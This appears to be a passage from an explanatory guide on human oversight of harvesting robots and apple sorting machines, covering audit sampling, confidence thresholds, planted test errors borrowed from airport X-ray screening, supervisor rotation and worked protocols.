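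A person beside the vine can lift a leaf, but a remote supervisor can't. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, says that monitoring depends on whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely. If the supervisor gets only the same picture that the robot couldn't interpret, those cues may not be accessible. A second camera angle would help, and so would a "can't tell" button that leaves the fruit on the plant.

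The CANOPIES robot sends a help request when it can't find a stalk, but not when it can see the stalk and has misjudged the grapes. Separate software estimates grape quality. *Human-robot harvesting plan negotiation*, by Dalmasso, Garcia-Ruiz and colleagues, reports that this software sorted bunches into six colour classes with 79% accuracy (averaged so that each class counts equally).

Dalmasso and colleagues also tried having people approve a whole plan. The robot proposed which bunches it would pick and which the person would pick, and 21 agronomy students and staff could accept the plan, ask for another or draw their own. The researchers told each group of seven a different figure for the accuracy of the robot's quality judgements. In the group told the robot was 95% accurate on both good and bad bunches, nobody accepted the first plan, while just over half did in a group told it was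 only 70% accurate on bad ones. With groups this small, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The plans had no correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone caught an error. But approving a plan takes far less time than approving every bunch, and it suits decisions about where a robot should work.

For individual fruit, the grower has to choose a confidence threshold below which the robot refers a pick to the supervisor. Suppose the robots on Farm A propose 10,000 picks, 250 of them wrong. The supervisor stops 80% of the wrong picks they see, and each wrong pick costs 30 cents, as in the earlier cost test. An audit finds that the errors are distributed as follows.

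| Robot's confidence | Picks | Wrong picks | Share wrong | Average saving per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 500 | 100 | 20% | 4.8 cents |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 1,500 | 75 | 5% | 1.2 cents |
| Above 0.90 | 8,000 | 75 | 0.9% | 0.2 cents |

A check costs 3.9 cents of the supervisor's time, so only the picks in the first row are worth referring. The supervisor then stops 80 of the 250 wrong picks and never sees 150 of them. If each wrong pick cost $1.50, the picks in the second row would be worth referring too, but 75 errors made with high confidence would still get past the supervisor.

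The quality of a machine's confidence scores can matter more than its overall accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability, probably because the second system was better at flagging its own mistakes. A grower choosing between two robots should therefore ask for a table like the one above, based on the grower's own crop, because a score of 0.90 doesn't mean that 90% of picks with that score are right.

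### Auditing both piles

A random audit can find the confident errors. If a share p of the machine's decisions is wrong, and the inspector recognises a share q of the wrong ones they examine, then in a sample of n:

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − p × q)^n

When 1% of decisions are wrong, an inspector who notices every error must check a sample of 299 decisions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and an inspector who notices 80% of errors must check 373. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), a standard for finding pests in traded plants, advises inspectors not to assume that they will notice every infested item.

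A sample of 299 decisions with no errors makes an error rate of 1% or more unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the machine makes no errors. A machine that gets only 0.3% of its decisions wrong would still have at least one error in 59% of such samples, so a rule that stopped it at the first error would stop a good machine more often than not. The grower needs to decide in advance how many errors are too many.

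Auditing a fixed percentage of every batch is a common mistake. A plant that checks 2% examines 20 apples from a batch of 1,000 and 400 from a batch of 20,000. If 1% of the apples in each batch are sorted incorrectly, the plant has an 18% chance of finding an error in the small batch and a 98% chance in the large one.

The sample must include fruit that the machine rejected or left behind. Suppose a sorter accepts 9,000 apples, 90 of them defective, and rejects 1,000, of which 200 are sound. An auditor who looks only at accepted apples sees a 1% error rate and misses more than two thirds of the errors. In the field, someone has to check the rows the robot has harvested for ripe fruit still on the plants.

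### When errors come in clusters

The formula assumes that errors are scattered independently, but one dirty camera or one bad batch can produce most of them. For example, if 19 of 20 robots make no errors and one gets 20% of its picks wrong, the fleet's error rate is 1%. The inspector in this example examines 300 berries and judges each one correctly.

| Where the 300 berries come from | Chance of finding an error |
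|---|---|
| One robot, chosen at random | 5% |
| The whole fleet, at random | 95% |
| 15 from each robot | 96% |

All three samples are the same size, but the first is almost useless. According to the International Plant Protection Convention, dividing a lot into parts and sampling each one almost always improves accuracy. For a sorter, the parts might be lanes, hours and growers' batches. Taking every hundredth apple is easy to automate, but if a ten-lane sorter feeds its lanes in turn, all the sampled apples come from the same lane.

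The inspector's errors can be correlated too. An inspector who catches 80% of defects may catch every bruise and no early rot. If rot causes one fault in five, and only one kind of fault occurs at a time, the sample of 373 gives a 78% chance of finding the fault instead of 95%. A larger sample wouldn't raise that above 80%, although a second inspector with different weaknesses might. To find defects inside the fruit, the plant has to cut some open or use another sensor.

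### Adding an imperfect scanner

Cutting fruit open to inspect it is slow and wastes the fruit, so a packhouse can use a scanner to choose which fruit to cut. Hort Innovation's *Scanning technologies for horticultural packhouses* (2021) examines this use of scanners for detecting pests and diseases in Australian exports. Inspectors commonly examine 600 items, which gives them a 95% chance of detecting an infestation that affects 0.5% of items. If they recognised only 90% of infested items, they would need to examine 665 to have the same chance.

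The report simulates scanning 1,000 items and then inspecting some of the scanner's rejects. If 5 of 1,000 fruit are infested, a scanner that flags 80% of infested fruit and wrongly flags 10% of clean fruit would flag about 4 infested and 100 clean ones. Infested fruit would make up nearly 4% of the flagged fruit, compared with 0.5% of the original 1,000, so a person would need to inspect only 74 flagged fruit for a 95% chance of finding at least one infested fruit.

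| Infested fruit flagged | Clean fruit wrongly flagged | Fruit to inspect by hand |
|---|---|---|
| No scanner | No scanner | 600 |
| 95% | 5% | 32 |
| 80% | 10% | 74 |
| 70% | 30% | 250 |

Wrongly flagging clean fruit does more harm than missing some infested fruit, because it mixes clean fruit into the flagged pile. Hort Innovation also advises against failing any lot on the scanner's result alone, since even a good scanner will flag some clean fruit in a large sample.

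These numbers come from simulations in which the person recognises every infested fruit they inspect. If the person recognised 80%, they would have to inspect almost the whole pile of about 104. The scanner also has to be independent of the sorter. A sorter that passes a browned apple will probably pass it again, so an audit sample chosen by the same machine would leave out the errors the audit is supposed to find. A colour sorter could be paired with a near-infrared scanner, provided someone has measured how well the scanner detects the relevant defect.

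### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Reviewers who make their own judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation can't be anchored by it, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring this order. It describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people decided pretrial cases with or without a computer's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and they anchored on it.

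On a harvesting screen, the supervisor would see a berry with a plain outline and answer "ripe", "unripe" or "can't tell". If the answer matches the robot's, the robot picks the berry or leaves it accordingly. If not, the screen shows the berry again with the robot's answer. At 7 seconds a look, 100 berries take just under 12 minutes, and a second look at ten disagreements adds about a minute. If the supervisor and the robot still disagree, the robot should leave the berry for the next pass. Showing some whole images without marks would also make the supervisor search for ripe fruit the robot overlooked.

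The drawback is that the supervisor can't save time by agreeing with the robot, and can't use the information in its answer until the second look.

Hurrying the supervisor could undo the benefit. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias "in its purest form" at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make the bias more common but seemed to worsen its effects. If there isn't time to judge every berry properly, a grower would probably do better to have the supervisor judge a tenth of them properly than all of them against a countdown.

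*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also suggests asking people for a reason when they agree with the machine as well as when they disagree. If packing plant staff must justify each apple they take back from the reject bin, they have an incentive to leave apples there, and asking for a reason in both cases would remove it. Asking every time would be too slow, but a plant could ask about a few randomly chosen decisions an hour.

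### Planting errors

An audit measures the machine and the supervisor together. To find out whether the supervisor is noticing errors, someone has to show them errors that the tester already knows about. *One year later* traces this idea to a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspection. Airports now routinely use software that adds images of guns, knives or bombs to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags, records whether the security officer responds, and immediately tells the officer the result.

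*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at one European airport over four years. Officers who caught more projected threats also did better in covert tests, where people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. The scores therefore measure a real ability, but they overstate it, because officers caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the projected ones.

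Measuring how well an individual supervisor catches errors takes many tests. If a supervisor catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%. With 160 out of 200, the interval narrows to between 74% and 85%. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per officer were enough for a reliability of 0.7 when the images were hard enough. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. For decisions that affect someone's job, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 tests.

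The planted errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one in six projected images looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The effect on the miss rate was small. Without the badly aligned images, officers would have missed 12.8% of the threats instead of 11.7%. A white patch pasted onto a strawberry could be much more obvious, so a grower should use photographs of real unripe berries of the same variety, taken in the same light.

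Those photographs should come from field audits, because a test built from picks that supervisors had already stopped would contain only errors that people can spot. Someone should also turn the berry over to establish the right answer before the test. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends the same order for testing AI judgement in science, where the tester establishes the answer independently before introducing a known error. Supervisors will learn to recognise old images, so the grower has to keep replacing them.

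Planted errors change the supervisor's behaviour as well as measuring it. They make errors more common and provide feedback, both of which should help. For example, the earlier supervisor has a sensitivity of 2.9 and checks a robot that gets 1 pick in 160 wrong. If 2% of the images are planted errors and the supervisor adjusts fully to the errors they see, they will catch 58% of the robot's wrong picks instead of 38%. Over 1,600 picks, the supervisor will stop two more bad berries but also refuse four or five more good ones. The change is worthwhile only if a bad pick costs more than about twice as much as a wrong refusal.

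### What to record about the supervisor

The catch rate alone doesn't show how well a supervisor distinguishes good berries from bad ones, because someone who refuses every berry catches every planted error. A supervisor who catches 80% of planted errors and refuses 2% of good berries has a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.9, while one who catches 90% and refuses 20% has a sensitivity of about 2.1. A refused berry is still on the plant, so a colleague in the field can check whether it was unripe.

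A supervisor's confidence and visible effort are poor evidence that an approval step catches errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote software. They were about equally confident on every task, though the share of defects they found varied substantially. They ran tests and inspected the results, but not in a way that would have exposed the hidden defect. Similarly, a supervisor who zooms in on every berry could miss a white patch on the far side.

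The audit results should go back to the supervisors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among the possible remedies for automation bias. A weekly audit figure would help supervisors form those expectations, because it includes the errors they missed.

### Rotation, practice and authority

The EU allows airport security officers to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, though evidence on how quickly to rotate them is limited. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that little is known about how officers' performance changes over time. The Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) cites one study in which performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. For people checking fruit, the earlier evidence on breaks suggests swapping every half hour, which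 is a reasonable start.

A grower could test that interval by planting errors. With ten planted errors an hour, detecting the fall from 80% to 60% considered earlier would take eight shifts for one supervisor, compared with more than 20 using only the robot's own errors.

Rotation should include some grading without the machine. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff lose skill because an automated checker does most of the work. With the best checker in the paper's example, people and machine together detect 99.3% of errors, but people alone detect only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. These numbers are illustrative, but the paper also cites a study of doctors performing colonoscopies without AI. They found growths in 28.4% of procedures before their hospitals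 introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. That study can't separate lost skill from other changes, such as a different mix of patients.

If a sorter's camera fails, the plant can also ask staff to reject more readily. In the same example, letting false alarms rise from 5% to 20% increases detection from 21.5% to 50.6%. This suits a sorting line, where someone can later recover good apples that were rejected.

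These checks only help if someone is allowed to act on the results. Checkers should be able to stop the machine without asking permission. It should also stop automatically when a check reaches a limit agreed in advance, so that a junior worker doesn't have to argue with a manager about a late delivery. Changing a threshold needs more care, and whoever does it should first look at both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

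### A protocol for a robot fleet

Suppose 20 strawberry robots each propose a pick every 6 seconds, or 12,000 an hour in total, and refer 2% of them to a person. Two people work with the fleet, one at a screen and one in the field, and swap every half hour. The grower accepts that 1% of picks will be unripe.

| Who | Looks at what | How often | What the result does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen supervisor | Proposed picks, with the robot's answer hidden | Each hour: 240 referred, 60 random confident picks and 12 planted errors | A refusal leaves the berry on the plant. Refusing a random confident pick triggers a field check of that robot |
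| Field auditor | 15 picked berries from each robot, turned over by hand | At the start, halfway through the shift, and when the light changes | 2 or more unripe berries stop that robot. 8 or more out of 300 stop the fleet |
| Field auditor | Ripe berries left on a random stretch of row behind each robot | At the same times | Too many prompt a review of the threshold, but no stop |
| Manager | Each supervisor's score on planted errors | Daily | Fewer than 30 caught out of 50 means someone else takes over the screen until the cause is clear |

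The screen work takes about 61% of one person's time, which leaves time to handle cases that arrive together. The arm picks another berry while a decision is pending. Each supervisor sees about 48 planted errors in an eight-hour shift, which is enough to detect a severe drop in attention but too few to rank two supervisors. The software must discard any approval of a planted error, since there is no berry there to pick.

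A properly working robot with a 1% error rate has about a 1% chance of failing a 15-berry check. With two checks a day, the fleet would have about two needless stops in a five-day week. A faulty robot that gets 20% of its picks wrong has an 83% chance of failing. But if the fault begins just after a check, the robot could pick 480 unripe berries in the four hours before the next one.

The randomly chosen confident picks are meant to shorten that delay. In four hours, a supervisor who catches 80% of errors would see twelve of the faulty robot's picks and have an 88% chance of refusing at least one. This check fails if the camera makes white berries look red, because the supervisor sees the same false colour. Only the field audit can reveal that fault. The supervisor would also refuse some picks by robots that are working properly, which would add roughly one short field check an hour.

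The prior approval and the hands-on audit follow from how harvesting works, but the planted errors and the rotation are borrowed from airport practice. Nobody has tested the four measures together on a farm.

### A protocol for a sorting line

Suppose a sorter handles 4 apples a second, or 14,400 an hour. It rejects about 10% and sends another 2% to a side lane. Two people again swap every half hour. The plant accepts up to 1% defective apples among those passed and up to 20% sound apples among those rejected.

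| Who | Looks at what | How often | What the result does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 50 apples of known grade, run through the sorter | At the start of the shift and after any change of threshold | 5 or more wrong grades keep the line stopped |
| Side-lane checker | Doubtful apples, with the sorter's grade hidden | About 288 an hour, plus 12 planted defective ones | A full lane slows the conveyor |
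| Auditor | 100 accepted and 50 rejected apples, from every lane and at random times | Each hour | 4 or more defective accepted apples stop the line. 16 or more sound rejects prompt a review of the threshold |
| Auditor | 1,000 accepted apples, run through a separate near-infrared scanner, and 74 of its rejects, cut open | Once for each grower's batch | Any browning means cutting more apples before the batch leaves |

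The planted apples are real apples, each with a small mark in the kind of ultraviolet dye that Pasternak and colleagues used on oranges. A lamp after the side lane lets the auditor recover any that the checker missed. Nobody should pack an apple that carries the dye.

When the line stops, staff hold every box packed since the last clean audit, up to about 12,700 apples, and sort the apples again after fixing the fault. Unlike in the field, the audit can therefore save fruit here, as long as no box leaves the plant before the next audit. Either worker can stop the line, but only the quality manager can change a threshold.

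If the auditor recognises 80% of defects, a line with its normal defect rate of 1% would stop needlessly after fewer than 1% of audits. If a fault raised the rate to 5%, the line would stop after the first full audit 57% of the time, and by the second 82% of the time. A plant that wants a faster response needs larger samples, because lowering the limit from 4 to 2 would stop a line working normally about once a day.

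The hourly audit is based on ordinary sampling theory. The scanner step is based on Hort Innovation's simulations, which covered pests rather than browning. The figure of 74 holds only if the scanner flags 80% of browned apples and 10% of sound ones, so the plant has to cut a few hundred apples of both kinds to check those rates before relying on the figure.
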